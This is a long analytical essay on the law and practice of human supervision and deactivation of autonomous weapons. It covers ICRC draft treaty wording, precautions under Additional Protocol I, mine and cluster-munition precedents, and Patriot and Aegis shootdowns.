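In the English wording that the ICRC quotes, the group concluded that control "is needed to uphold compliance with international law". The sentence does not specify *human* control, and the report does not explain what control consists of. States that wanted meaningful human control could welcome the conclusion, as could states that thought a well-tested weapon with fixed limits provided enough control.

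The surviving limits are recommendations. Acheson (2023) writes in *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox* that the phrase "when necessary, states should" is one of several caveats that turn commitments into suggestions. Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* argues that the passage may even weaken the law by letting states decide whether any limits are needed. That seems too harsh, because the same paragraph begins by obliging states to comply with humanitarian law throughout a weapon's life, so a state that needs a time limit to comply must still impose one. But the paragraph gives commanders very little help in judging when a time limit is needed.

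The adopted report does not explain why the power to interrupt disappeared or name the governments that objected. Article 36's *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* recounts that the meeting excluded observer states, international organisations and campaigners on the last day, at Russia's insistence. Under the consensus rule, a single objection would have been enough to remove the power. Any government that objected may not have opposed deactivation itself, since Russia endorsed a form of it the following year and the European states had already proposed one. A government could accept the ability to stop a weapon as sensible practice and still refuse the word "must". The list of limits is also explicitly incomplete, so the omission does not amount to a decision against deactivation.

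The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2023), its statement after the meeting, was more favourable than the campaigners' verdicts. The ICRC considered the agreed limits on targets, duration, area and scale important and necessary for users to comply with the law, and thought the structure could form the basis for new rules. But it found the categories too general to constrain anyone, and asked states to add "effective human supervision and timely intervention and deactivation". It answered the argument that existing law was enough by saying that humanitarian law "is not a static body of law" and has always developed in response to new weapons and military practices.

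## The Red Cross drafts treaty language, 2024 to 2026

In 2023 the ICRC asked the expert group to add supervision, intervention and deactivation to the limits the group had just agreed on. Ten months later, the ICRC drafted a clause that states could put into a treaty, in its *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*, dated 19 March 2024. It explained its legal reasoning in an October 2025 paper and issued a revised version dated that December.

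The new wording requires states to ensure that people can supervise and stop a weapon "to the maximum extent feasible", whereas the ICRC's 2021 recommendation mentioned no exception. It also adds a requirement that a weapon nobody can stop in time must destroy itself or make itself inoperable. The feasibility exception weakens the original requirement on paper, but its effect in practice depends on who judges feasibility, when they judge it, and how well an automatic mechanism can replace a person.

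### The wording compared

The legal paper contains two versions of the requirement, one in its discussion of precautions and a shorter one in its closing list of recommendations.

| | 2021 recommendation | 2024 submission | Legal paper, discussion | Legal paper, closing list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human supervision, intervention and deactivation | Required | Required "to the maximum extent feasible" | The weapon's design must allow it | Required "to the maximum extent feasible" |
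| Self-destruction or self-neutralization | Not mentioned | Required if the user cannot intervene and deactivate in time | Required if the design does not allow human control | Required where human control is not feasible |
| Back-up self-deactivation | Not mentioned | Required | Required | Not mentioned |

In 2021 the ICRC wanted states to ensure that humans actually supervised autonomous weapons. Since 2024 it has asked for "the ability for a human user" to supervise, so an army could claim to comply if its operator had a working display but was not looking at it. The ICRC also added "where appropriate" before "deactivate", which is sensible because shutting down a ship's missile defence may be more dangerous than cancelling one engagement.

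The versions also differ on when a weapon needs an automatic mechanism. The 2024 submission does not require one for a munition that can receive a stop command but cannot send pictures back, because the user can still intervene. The closing list does require one for that munition if effective supervision is not feasible. The later wording is better, because an operator who cannot see what is happening is unlikely to know when to send the command.

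The ICRC relaxed the requirement for human control but tightened some other restrictions. In 2021 it had given military objectives by nature as an example of a limit on targets. It now wants treaty rules to allow attacks only on these objects. The legal paper would also confine autonomous weapons to situations without civilians or civilian objects, whereas the 2024 submission referred more loosely to avoiding concentrations of them. A munition that searched a town for trucks would still be unacceptable even if it destroyed itself after an hour.

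The submission suggests that states could exempt a weapon while its crew uses it in a non-autonomous mode. A Patriot battery, for example, would be exempt from the restrictions while its operator decides on each engagement, but not once the crew switches to automatic fire.

The phrase "a human user" leaves open which person must be able to stop the weapon. Lawyers disagree about who is responsible for the legal judgements, as Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) explain in a study for SIPRI, also titled *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. Some assign them to a single commander who authorises the weapon and oversees its operation. Others think several people in the chain of command can share them, if it is clear who decides what and when. Sharing them could satisfy the ICRC's clause, but it would fail in practice if an officer who learned that refugees were approaching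 could not quickly reach the person with the stop control.

The ICRC did not explain why it added the feasibility condition. It may have done so because a user can limit a weapon's effects either with a stop command or by choosing a weapon that reliably stops by itself. That would fit the ICRC's 2024 statement that the law requires control over a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily direct control over the weapon at every stage. SIPRI similarly wrote in 2023 that compliance requires the people responsible to be able to reasonably foresee and limit what the weapon does.

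### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

The ICRC derives the need for a stop control from the existing law on attacks. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. If an autonomous weapon strikes several times, the definition does not specify whether the strikes are one attack or several, or when an attack begins.

The ICRC considers each time the weapon selects and strikes a target to be a separate attack, which begins when a person activates the weapon. If a commander activates a weapon at noon and it hits radars at one, three and five o'clock, there are three attacks, which all began at noon and lasted one, three and five hours.

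The ICRC gives two reasons for this reading. First, people must make the legal assessments, and with an autonomous weapon they can be sure of doing so only before they activate it. Second, the CCW's 1996 protocol on mines applies several rules on attacks when someone lays a mine, before it explodes.

The argument for a stop control then has four steps:

1. Every strike is an attack that begins at activation.
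2. Article 57(2)(b) requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful, and this duty lasts until the strike lands.
3. Attackers must go on collecting information during the attack, as far as feasible. Instructions issued beforehand are not enough by themselves.
4. A weapon's design must therefore allow its user to monitor the circumstances, intervene and deactivate it in time.

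On the ICRC's reading, the duty to cancel an attack covers the whole five hours before the last radar strike. If an attack began only when the sensors found a match, the duty would cover perhaps the last few seconds, when the user may not know that a strike is coming.

Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, disagrees with the ICRC about how much of the legal work a user can finish before activation. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, examines a neighbouring duty, the obligation in Article 57(2)(a)(i) to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. Sari divides verification into four elements:

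- gathering information;
- assessing how reliable it is;
- deciding whether the target is lawful;
- identifying the particular person or object to attack.

A commander who sends a weapon to find tanks can decide beforehand that enemy tanks are lawful targets. But the duty to verify concerns the actual tank the weapon will hit, which nobody has identified yet. Sari concludes that the user cannot complete verification at activation, and that the duty continues until the weapon has found a specific target. The user also cannot finish assessing proportionality until then, because that assessment requires a verified military target.

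This reasoning supports the ICRC's view that legal duties continue while the weapon searches, but it does not show that a person must be watching. Sari examines how people and machines divide the elements of verification. If software may lawfully carry out the last element, the case for a human supervisor is weaker. The ICRC would allow a machine to do technical tasks, but insists that a person must judge whether those tasks are enough to make an attack lawful.

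The law on this point is unsettled. Sari notes that Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac left open how long an assessment remains valid after activation and whether the user must keep it up to date. If the user does not have to update it, the case for requiring supervision is much weaker.

### When stopping is not feasible

Article 57(2)(b) applies only if it "becomes apparent" that an attack would be unlawful. A commander who receives no information after launch will never learn that refugees have entered the area, so a literal reading would give armies an incentive not to monitor their attacks. The duty to keep gathering information partly addresses this problem, but it requires only what is feasible, and a commander whose munition has no transmitter can truthfully say that tracking it was not feasible.

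Stopping the weapon raises a similar difficulty. The article contains no explicit exception for attacks that cannot be stopped. The customary rule, which also binds states outside the protocol, requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend an attack, and the ICRC describes the duty in those terms. Neither the article nor the customary rule expressly requires armies to buy weapons they can recall.

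Armies have never treated the duty as a ban on weapons they cannot recall, such as artillery shells. A shell's short flight does not fully explain this, because armed forces also did not consider early Tomahawk cruise missiles unlawful for lacking a data link to redirect them, though the missiles could fly for more than an hour.

A better distinction is what the user knows at launch. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a command bunker has checked that bunker and its surroundings. Civilians may still arrive during the flight, but the officer knows where the missile will strike and roughly when. The user of an autonomous weapon has checked only a target description and an area, so the original judgement can become wrong in many more ways. This is a strong reason to require a stop control on these weapons, but it does not prove that existing law already requires one.

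The history of mines suggests that existing law does not go that far. States adopted special rules on monitoring mines and making them harmless, which would have been largely unnecessary if the general duty to cancel attacks had already required this. The ICRC's argument is therefore more persuasive as a case for a new treaty rule than as a reading of existing law. The ICRC itself says that existing law does not answer every question, but also that a rigorous legal review of new weapons should already lead to many of its proposed limits.

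### Choosing a weapon that can be stopped

The ICRC answers the objection about feasibility by pointing to the attacker's choice of weapon. An attacker cannot excuse a missing precaution merely because the autonomous weapon it chose made that precaution impossible. If another available weapon would have allowed the precaution, the law may require the attacker to use that one. The ICRC applies this reasoning to weapons that select and strike targets too fast for a person to intervene, and to weapons that make it impossible to warn civilians.

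Suppose an army wants to destroy a parked radar vehicle on a road that civilians sometimes use. It can send a fast munition that nobody can stop, or a slower one that an operator can call off. If the radar will be there all afternoon, the rules on precautions would favor the slower munition, because it does the same job and gives the operator a chance to protect passing civilians. If the radar is about to guide missiles against the army's aircraft, the slower munition may arrive too late to be a real alternative.

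The ICRC says that, instead of an autonomous weapon, the attacker may have to use one whose operator selects the target, if this would reduce the harm to civilians and is feasible in the circumstances. If only autonomous weapons are available, the attacker may have to choose one that allows rapid intervention.

States have already accepted a similar principle for mines. Under *Amended Protocol II* (1996), the CCW protocol on mines and booby-traps, whether a precaution is feasible depends partly on the availability and feasibility of alternatives. The provision does not apply to autonomous weapons in general, but it shows that states can write the comparison into a treaty.

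The ICRC says only that the law "may" require the other weapon. Any such requirement would depend on the army having one, so it would not apply where a government has bought only munitions that nobody can stop.

The ICRC says that equipping a weapon with a self-deactivation mechanism, a sensor-based fuse or some future device does not by itself satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions.

Others are more willing to rely on machines. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac describe three positions in the CCW debate:

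- People must make the judgements that the law requires, and cannot leave them to machines.
- Reducing unlawful harm matters more than who or what makes the judgement.
- People alone are responsible for applying the law, but they may rely on technical systems, and perhaps should, when this is more likely to reduce harm.

A supporter of the third position could prefer a reliable timer to a tired operator with an unreliable radio. That may be right for a particular mission, but making it a general rule would require evidence about how often each fails. A timer also cannot react to a change during the mission.

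The ICRC says automatic features are not enough, but accepts them where human control is not feasible. These positions are compatible because the proposed rules would add to existing law without replacing it. A commander with a self-destructing munition would still have to verify targets, limit the area and take every other feasible precaution.

### What "to the maximum extent feasible" permits

Because feasibility depends partly on military considerations, a government could argue that a radio link is not feasible because it would reveal a weapon's position or because an enemy would jam it. The ICRC's exception is wider on this point than that of the seven European states, which had excused the lack of a way to deactivate a weapon only if one was "technically not feasible". However, the European states did not ask for an automatic mechanism in such cases.

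The word "maximum" should make the requirement stricter. *Amended Protocol II* uses the same phrase, "to the maximum extent feasible", for troops who take control of a mined area. To that extent, they must maintain the fences, markings and monitoring, or create them if necessary, until the mines are cleared. That is a demanding standard for soldiers who may not have laid the mines, so it would be odd to read the phrase as an excuse for mere inconvenience.

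The time at which states judge feasibility is more important. If they judge it only at the time of attack, the twenty-minute munition qualifies for the exception simply because its designers left out a radio receiver.

The 2024 submission is open to this reading because its clause concerns measures "in the use of" autonomous weapons. The legal paper is clearer because it calls for rules on both development and use, and says weapons "need to be designed" to allow human control. Negotiators who want a serious requirement would do better to adopt the later wording. The twenty-minute munition would then need a receiver if its designers could reasonably fit one, even if it destroyed itself on time.

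The weapon that waits for submarines in deep water, where communication is difficult and civilians are rare, is a better candidate for the exception. Under a strict reading of the 2021 recommendation, a state could not use this weapon unless someone could supervise and deactivate it. Under the later texts, a state could use it if continuous human control was not feasible and the weapon became inoperable on its own.

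The ICRC thus gave up part of its 2019 standard, which called supervision, intervention and deactivation absolute minimum requirements. It moved closer to the 2020 proposal by Boulanin and colleagues, which allowed for a few narrow cases without a supervisor. The change makes the rule more workable for weapons like the one in deep water, with little added risk to civilians. But it would weaken the rule for weapons used where links usually work if governments could decide for themselves that a link was too inconvenient.

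Some commentators want stricter rules. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) describes a range of options, from the ability to cancel, suspend or modify attacks to direct control "at all times". It favours human supervision throughout the operation, with the ability to intervene, partly because of gender and racial bias in artificial intelligence. Bias is a serious problem in systems that classify people, but the ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people, whether or not they are supervised. Bias is a much weaker reason to require constant control over a weapon that recognises radar signals or submarines.

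### Sea mines that must become harmless

The idea that a weapon should disable itself when people no longer control it is more than a century old. The Hague convention of 1907 on automatic contact mines, in the text published by the US State Department, contains three rules on how weapons must work:

- An unanchored mine must become harmless no more than one hour after the person who laid it ceases to control it.
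- An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose.
- A torpedo must become harmless if it misses.

The convention also refers to a form of supervision, the surveillance of anchored mines. Countries at war must do their utmost to make these mines harmless within a limited time. If the mines are no longer under surveillance, the countries must warn shipping about the danger zones as soon as military needs permit.

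The rules are a useful model for drafting, but there is little evidence that they worked. The convention applied only if every country fighting in a war had joined it. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines*, a legal history of the treaty, the convention has never strictly applied in any war, although it has influenced customary law.

It also covered only mines that explode on contact, effectively leaving out modern influence mines, which can react to a passing ship without touching it. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons avoids that mistake because it does not depend on a particular sensor or kind of software.

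### Landmines and the figures in Amended Protocol II

*Amended Protocol II* offers a closer precedent for the choice between human control and an automatic mechanism. It allows armies to hand-lay anti-personnel mines that lack automatic mechanisms only if they mark and fence the area, have soldiers monitor it and clear the mines before leaving. Otherwise, the mines must be able to destroy and deactivate themselves. Armies may leave mines that spray fragments in one direction unfenced for up to 72 hours if the mines are right beside the unit that placed them and soldiers keep civilians out.

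The ICRC borrowed the wording from another rule, which covers remotely delivered mines other than anti-personnel mines, such as anti-vehicle mines delivered by artillery or aircraft. Such a mine must have an effective self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism and a back-up self-deactivation feature, so that it stops working as a mine when it "no longer serves the military purpose" for which it was placed.

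In the protocol, this duty applies only "to the extent feasible". The ICRC removed that condition from the automatic mechanisms and placed a similar one on human control. Its draft is therefore stricter about weapons that nobody can stop than the rule it is based on.

The 2024 submission takes its definitions of self-destruction and self-deactivation from the treaty on cluster munitions but does not define self-neutralization. States could use the definition in *Amended Protocol II*.

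The protocol's technical annex sets failure limits for anti-personnel mines that are delivered from a distance or laid by hand outside marked areas. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. With the back-up included, no more than one in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days.

For 1,000 activated mines, the limits are as follows:

- After 30 days, at most 1,000 × 10% = 100 mines may have failed to destroy themselves.
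- After 120 days, at most 1,000 × 0.1% = 1 mine may still function.

If all 100 remaining mines depend on the back-up, it must disable at least 99 of them. An army can therefore meet the standard with a self-destruction mechanism that fails one time in 10 and a back-up that fails one time in 100, since 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000. If a better self-destruction mechanism leaves only 50 mines, the back-up can fail one time in 50.

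The multiplication is valid only if a fault in the first mechanism does not make the back-up more likely to fail. A back-up that relies on the battery running out can help, because if a dead battery stops the self-destruction timer, a fuse that needs the same battery cannot set off the mine.

The protocol sets no such figures for anti-vehicle mines, and the ICRC proposed none for autonomous weapons. The ICRC asks for an "effective" mechanism, but a state could call a mechanism effective even if it failed 10 per cent of the time. Without a back-up, 100 of every 1,000 weapons might then remain dangerous.

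The omission of the back-up from the closing list therefore matters, and the ICRC does not explain it. The list may simply be a shortened version of the discussion, which still includes the demand for a back-up. But the ICRC left the list unchanged in the revised edition, and the new executive summary omits the back-up too. Governments often copy recommendations from such lists, so they could easily adopt the weaker version.

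The loss would matter little for a drone that falls to the ground when its battery runs out, because it can no longer search for targets, although any explosive on board may still be dangerous. It would matter more for a weapon that can wait for months on the ground or the seabed. If that weapon's timer fails, only the back-up prevents it from attacking long after its users have left.

### Cluster munitions and the limits of the precedents

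Cluster munitions provide the strictest example of automatic safeguards. The ICRC's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008), an edition of the treaty adopted in Dublin that May, contains an exemption for certain weapons that release a few explosive submunitions. There must be fewer than ten of these, and each must:

- weigh more than four kilograms;
- detect and engage a single target object;
- have an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
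- have an electronic self-deactivating feature.

A weapon qualifies only if it meets all these conditions, with no exception for conditions that are not feasible to meet. The ICRC counts sensor-fused munitions, which search for a target as they fall, as autonomous weapons. States have therefore already regulated one kind of autonomous weapon by requiring automatic safeguards, without requiring that anyone be able to call it back. This precedent supports the ICRC's decision to allow such weapons in some cases, but states made the exemption narrow.

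The landmine precedent is less encouraging, since a large majority of states later banned anti-personnel mines altogether. The ICRC's approach accounts for this, as it would also ban autonomous weapons that target people and rely on automatic mechanisms only for weapons aimed at objects.

Even for mines aimed at objects, states struggled to agree on how long the weapons should remain dangerous. A 2006 CCW negotiating text on mines other than anti-personnel mines identified their "active life" as one of the most controversial issues. States are likely to have a similar argument over autonomous weapons, since a longer active life is often a military advantage.

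*Amended Protocol II* also let states postpone compliance for existing anti-personnel mines by up to nine years. The ICRC's submission does not propose a transition period for autonomous weapons. If a treaty allowed a long one, older weapons without a stop control or an automatic mechanism could remain in use for much of the period when armies are adopting new ones.

### What an automatic mechanism cannot do

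Self-destruction and deactivation mechanisms on landmines mainly prevent harm after the weapons have served their purpose. The ICRC's requirement for human supervision is also meant to prevent unlawful strikes during an operation, which the automatic mechanisms do much less to prevent.

In the valley example, a weapon on a timer would keep searching after the refugees arrived. If they are equally likely to arrive at any moment of the mission, half the mission will remain on average. That is 10 minutes for a 20-minute munition, 3 hours for a 6-hour one and 15 days for a weapon with a 30-day timer. An automatic mechanism is therefore a tolerable substitute for a person only if the mission is short or civilians are very unlikely to appear.

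In the ICRC's draft, the clause on automatic mechanisms does not limit how long a mission can last. It requires the weapon to stop functioning when it no longer serves the military purpose for which it was launched. An army that wants to block a road to tanks could say its weapon serves that purpose for as long as tanks might come. The draft's separate restriction on duration should prevent this, but it doesn't specify a maximum time either. A treaty could require the user to set an end time before activation and require the mechanism to enforce it.

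The draft also leaves a gap when communications fail. It requires an automatic mechanism for weapons that "do not allow" a person to intervene. A munition with a radio is designed to allow intervention, but doesn't allow it while an enemy is jamming the signal. If the clause covers only the weapon's design, the munition needs no automatic mechanism and may keep searching after its operator loses contact. If the clause also covers conditions in use, almost every remotely supervised weapon needs one, because an enemy could jam any of them.

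The 1907 rule on unanchored mines deals with this problem more directly, because its one-hour limit begins when the person who laid the mine stops controlling it. Negotiators could likewise require a munition to disable itself within a fixed period after losing contact. This would prevent an enemy from stopping an attack immediately by jamming the signal, while still limiting how long the weapon could operate without supervision. An hour would be too long for a munition that searches a road, so the period would have to depend on the weapon and the place.

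## Whether weapons in use can be supervised and stopped

The effect of a treaty rule on supervision depends on what armed forces already do. The ICRC wrote in 2021 that almost all autonomous weapons had an operator who watched them in real time and could step in, and it repeated this in its later legal paper. If that is right, the rule would mostly preserve existing practice. The claim is largely right for air defence systems in that operators generally have some way to stop the weapon. But it is much less certain that they could do so before a wrongful strike, and mines usually have no operator.

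### The basis of the claim

The ICRC gave no source for the claim in 2021, and it gives none for the general statement in the legal paper. It cites a source only for the next sentence, on close-in guns and tank protection systems. That source is a 2015 working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a research group in Washington. In the summary at the front of the revised edition, the ICRC writes more cautiously that armed forces "often" supervise these weapons.

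It is also unclear whether the ICRC is counting individual weapons or types of weapon. Mines are autonomous weapons by its definition, and they almost certainly far outnumber ships' guns, but the legal paper treats them as an exception. Counting types gives a better result, but the ICRC's 2021 list of types in use includes missiles and sensor-fused munitions without explaining how anyone would supervise them after launch.

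In 2021 the ICRC also listed "authorize" among the actions an operator could take. A weapon that waits for authorisation is not autonomous while it waits, so some of this supervision may occur in modes outside the definition of an autonomous weapon.

Public datasets do not settle whether weapons in use can be supervised and stopped. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, describe two large ones, one from SIPRI covering 381 weapon systems and one by the researcher Heather Roff covering 284. Both record what the weapons can do, such as select a target, but as Bode and Watts describe them, neither records how often crews use an automatic mode or overrule it.

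### Air and missile defence

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who study international relations, catalogued 28 air defence systems using manufacturers' marketing, government fact sheets, think-tank reports and press coverage. The catalogue covers 11 close-in weapons such as the Phalanx, 11 systems that defend a wider area and 6 that intercept ballistic missiles. They then examined how people and machines had interacted when four air defence systems shot down airliners or friendly aircraft.

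In automatic mode, several close-in systems reportedly take about six seconds to engage a target after detecting it. The Russian S-400, which has a much longer range, reportedly takes nine to ten seconds. An operator who first learns of a threat when the system detects it can hardly assess it that quickly. But these figures measure only how fast the system can act, and a crew watching an airliner on a long-range radar may have minutes to assess it.

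What the display shows also limits the operator. Thales, which makes the Crotale system, says radar shows "something on a screen, but you don't know what it is", and that an infrared camera lets the operator tell a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone. Thales was advertising the camera, but it fairly described what an operator sees without one.

Bode and Watts conclude that decades of use have quietly lowered the standard of human control that states accept, and left operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". Their catalogue is good evidence that automation has grown, but weaker evidence of what states accept, because governments keep rules of engagement secret and operators may seldom use a system's automatic mode. Bode and Watts acknowledge both limits.

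An essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that a ship may defend itself better without a human in the loop at superhuman speeds, and that the appearance of human control can distract from other ways of making weapons safe. This is persuasive for a missile seconds from impact, but not as a case against supervision in air defence generally, because in some of the worst accidents the operators had a minute or more.

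### Two allied aircraft shot down in 2003

American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, killing three aircrew. In the first case, the battery's crew had time to hold fire but saw no reason to doubt the machine. In the second, an officer unintentionally triggered a launch.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, reconstructs what the Patriot crew saw. A symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, most likely because its transponder had lost power without alerting the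 pilot and navigator. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

A minute is several times the seven to ten seconds that reviews of automated driving discuss for a distracted driver. The inquiry found that waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew had practised against generic threats and had not concentrated on spotting false alarms. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were so broad that a descending aircraft could meet them.

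The crew were also poorly informed because their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. It describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning cut off from headquarters rather than automated.

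*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), an American military news report, says that US Central Command found the Patriot crew had followed procedures and rules of engagement. Following them more strictly would therefore not have saved the Tornado. The crew had the power and the time to veto the firing, but the procedures gave them little reason to.

Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher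 fired, destroying a US Navy F/A-18.

Patriot operators can also abort a missile in flight. An Army board concluded that there had been enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand for the officer. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of air defence systems, calls this hindsight bias. Even if the board was right, the officer would have had to realise that the order to prepare had started an attack, and then that the target was false, while the missile was in flight.

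### What the inquiries found about automation

In 2004, the Army's air defence commander asked Hawley's laboratory to explain how the Patriot shootdowns had come about. The researchers read the inquiry documents, interviewed staff and watched crews train. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) traces the shootdowns to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but developers did not fully correct the problem, and the crews' training did not include the warnings.

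As the Patriot missile system became more automatic, its operators went from controlling it to supervising it, but the Army still trained them mainly in routines. One Army inquiry criticised "rote drills" and considered the system too lethal for crews with such limited training. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent twelve years concentrating on ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft.

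The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, also found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust its software. It thought this design suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for the war in Iraq, where coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot batteries engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles.

Those numbers explain why trust was so misleading. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is one for every 20,500, which sounds very safe. But American Patriot units carried out only 11 engagements in all, so the two errors made up 18 per cent of them. Had the same two errors occurred among 200 genuine missile engagements, they would have made up about 1 per cent. An operator deciding whether to believe an alarm needs to know how many alarms are false, and that depends on how many real missiles the enemy is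 firing. (Sorties are a rough measure, since one aircraft may pass several batteries and another none.)

Holding fire would have had its own risks. The Board judged that Patriot had intercepted eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth, and none of them caused damage or deaths. The Board still recommended a protocol with more operator oversight and control. The psychologist, Hawley, later reported in a letter in *Controlling armed robots* that the Army was slowly backing away from Patriot's fully automatic mode.

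According to Bode and Watts, Patriot crews also began to need specific authorisation from an Air Force authority before engaging. They quote Hawley as saying that this took Patriot "out of the fight", because a ballistic missile leaves so little time to ask. Requiring a second human decision can therefore defeat the weapon's purpose if the person making it is too far away.

The Army boards' reports and the Defense Science Board's full report are classified, so outsiders must rely on summaries and on Hawley's account. The public accounts agree that the two crews had means of preventing or aborting the attacks, but that poor training, displays and procedures made those means nearly useless.

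### What crews did with more time or less

CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from a Georgetown University research centre, compares the Army's Patriot with Aegis, the Navy's shipboard combat system, and concludes that organisations can use similar technology very differently. Aegis crews have made fatal mistakes too.

In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. Its captain decided to fire about four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar, while his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. His operators had told him that the aircraft was descending, when it was not, partly because the system had automatically changed the aircraft's track number. Another American warship, USS *Sides*, had no Aegis but received the same radar data. In the same four minutes, its captain judged that the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter and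 did not fire.

An Iranian crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Tehran in January 2020. By the Iranian account that Bode and Watts cite, the operator had about ten seconds and tried to ask for permission, but could not get through because of jamming or heavy network traffic. It is unclear whether the system was in manual or automatic mode.

These cases cannot show how often supervision fails. Bode and Watts chose them because something had gone wrong, and the press rarely reports when an operator correctly stops a launch. Without a count of those stopped launches, nobody outside the armed forces can say whether the accidents are typical.

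### Tank protection systems

Active protection systems on tanks detect an incoming rocket or missile and try to destroy it just before it hits. The ICRC says their users, like those of ships' close-in guns, can cancel or suspend an attack when necessary.

A tank crew is unlikely to have time to intervene when an automatic defence system responds to a single rocket. A rocket fired from 150 metres away at 300 metres a second arrives in half a second. In that time, the crew would have to notice the alarm, decide and press a button, and many drivers need longer than that just to touch the brake. In practice, crews can supervise such a system only by deciding when to switch the automatic mode on and off, for example by turning it off while soldiers or civilians are beside the tank.

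This may be enough in open country, where the target is a projectile and only people nearby are in danger. It is a weaker safeguard in a street, where someone can step out of a doorway after the crew has looked. Bode and Watts left tank protection out of their catalogue to keep its purpose clear, but suggested it as a promising subject for research on how people and machines interact.

### Loitering munitions

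The operator of a loitering munition may have a video feed and several minutes to study it, so supervision should be easier than with a ship's gun. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) catalogued 24 of these weapons, which at least 16 states had acquired, and studied their use in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and, from 2022, Ukraine. They again relied on open sources.

Manufacturers advertise most of the 24 as requiring the operator to authorise the strike, and as letting the operator monitor the munition over a two-way data link and call off the attack if circumstances change. Bode and Watts point out that a munition that requires this authorisation does not fit neatly into the category of autonomous weapons, because a person authorises the use of force. The ability to call off an attack is therefore best documented on weapons that the ICRC's requirement may not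 cover.

They contrast these munitions with the Israeli Harpy, which is designed to attack air defence radars and which experts often describe as autonomous. It is unclear whether any armed force has used weapons like the Harpy in an autonomous mode. The companion *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) covers the weapons' development and automated functions, but readers cannot tell from advertised functions what an operator did on a given day.

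Bode and Watts concede that gaps in the public data fundamentally limit what anyone can conclude about the quality of human control in real operations. A brochure can show that a weapon has an abort button, but not how late in the final dive the button works, whether the picture is clear enough to reveal a civilian, or whether the link still works when jammed.

Even so, they argue that humans may control these weapons more in name than in practice, and that armed forces appear to have used them against people and in populated areas. In a post for the ICRC's law and policy blog, Bode and Watts (2023) call this a problematic precedent and a reason for binding rules. The study's support for a treaty is unsurprising, since Article 36 collaborated on it. The evidence about where and against whom armies used the munitions supports the ICRC's limits on targets and places more directly than it supports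 any conclusion about supervision.

### Mines and other weapons without a supervisor

Soldiers normally cannot monitor a mine after laying it. They may be far away, and the mine explodes as soon as something sets it off, so nobody has time to intervene. Some mines have a self-destruct timer, but this does not protect a farmer who arrives before it runs out.

The ICRC acknowledges that armed forces have used mines with far fewer restrictions than other autonomous weapons, and with unacceptable consequences for civilians. Armed forces have also used mines for much longer than loitering munitions, so the history of mines is a reason not to assume that armies will supervise autonomous weapons just because they should.

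Sensor-fused munitions search for targets so briefly as they fall that a person could do little to intervene, even with perfect information. Users control them almost entirely by choosing where and when to release them. The ICRC's description of real-time supervision as nearly universal fits systems that stay beside their crews, such as ships' guns and missile batteries, but it fits poorly for weapons that travel away from their users.

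### Drones that lose their link

Militaries can counter jamming by protecting the link between drone and operator, as Russian forces in Ukraine do with fibre-optic cables, or by letting the drone continue without an operator.

When a drone loses its link and carries on with an attack, whether the ICRC's requirement for supervision and deactivation would apply depends on whether an operator had already chosen the target. Suppose an operator picks out a tank on the video, the drone locks on to it, and the link fails 20 seconds before impact. The drone follows that tank and no other. Locking on does not by itself make a weapon autonomous, so the requirement would not apply. It would apply to a drone that loses its link earlier and attacks the first vehicle that matches its description of a tank, because that drone is autonomous.

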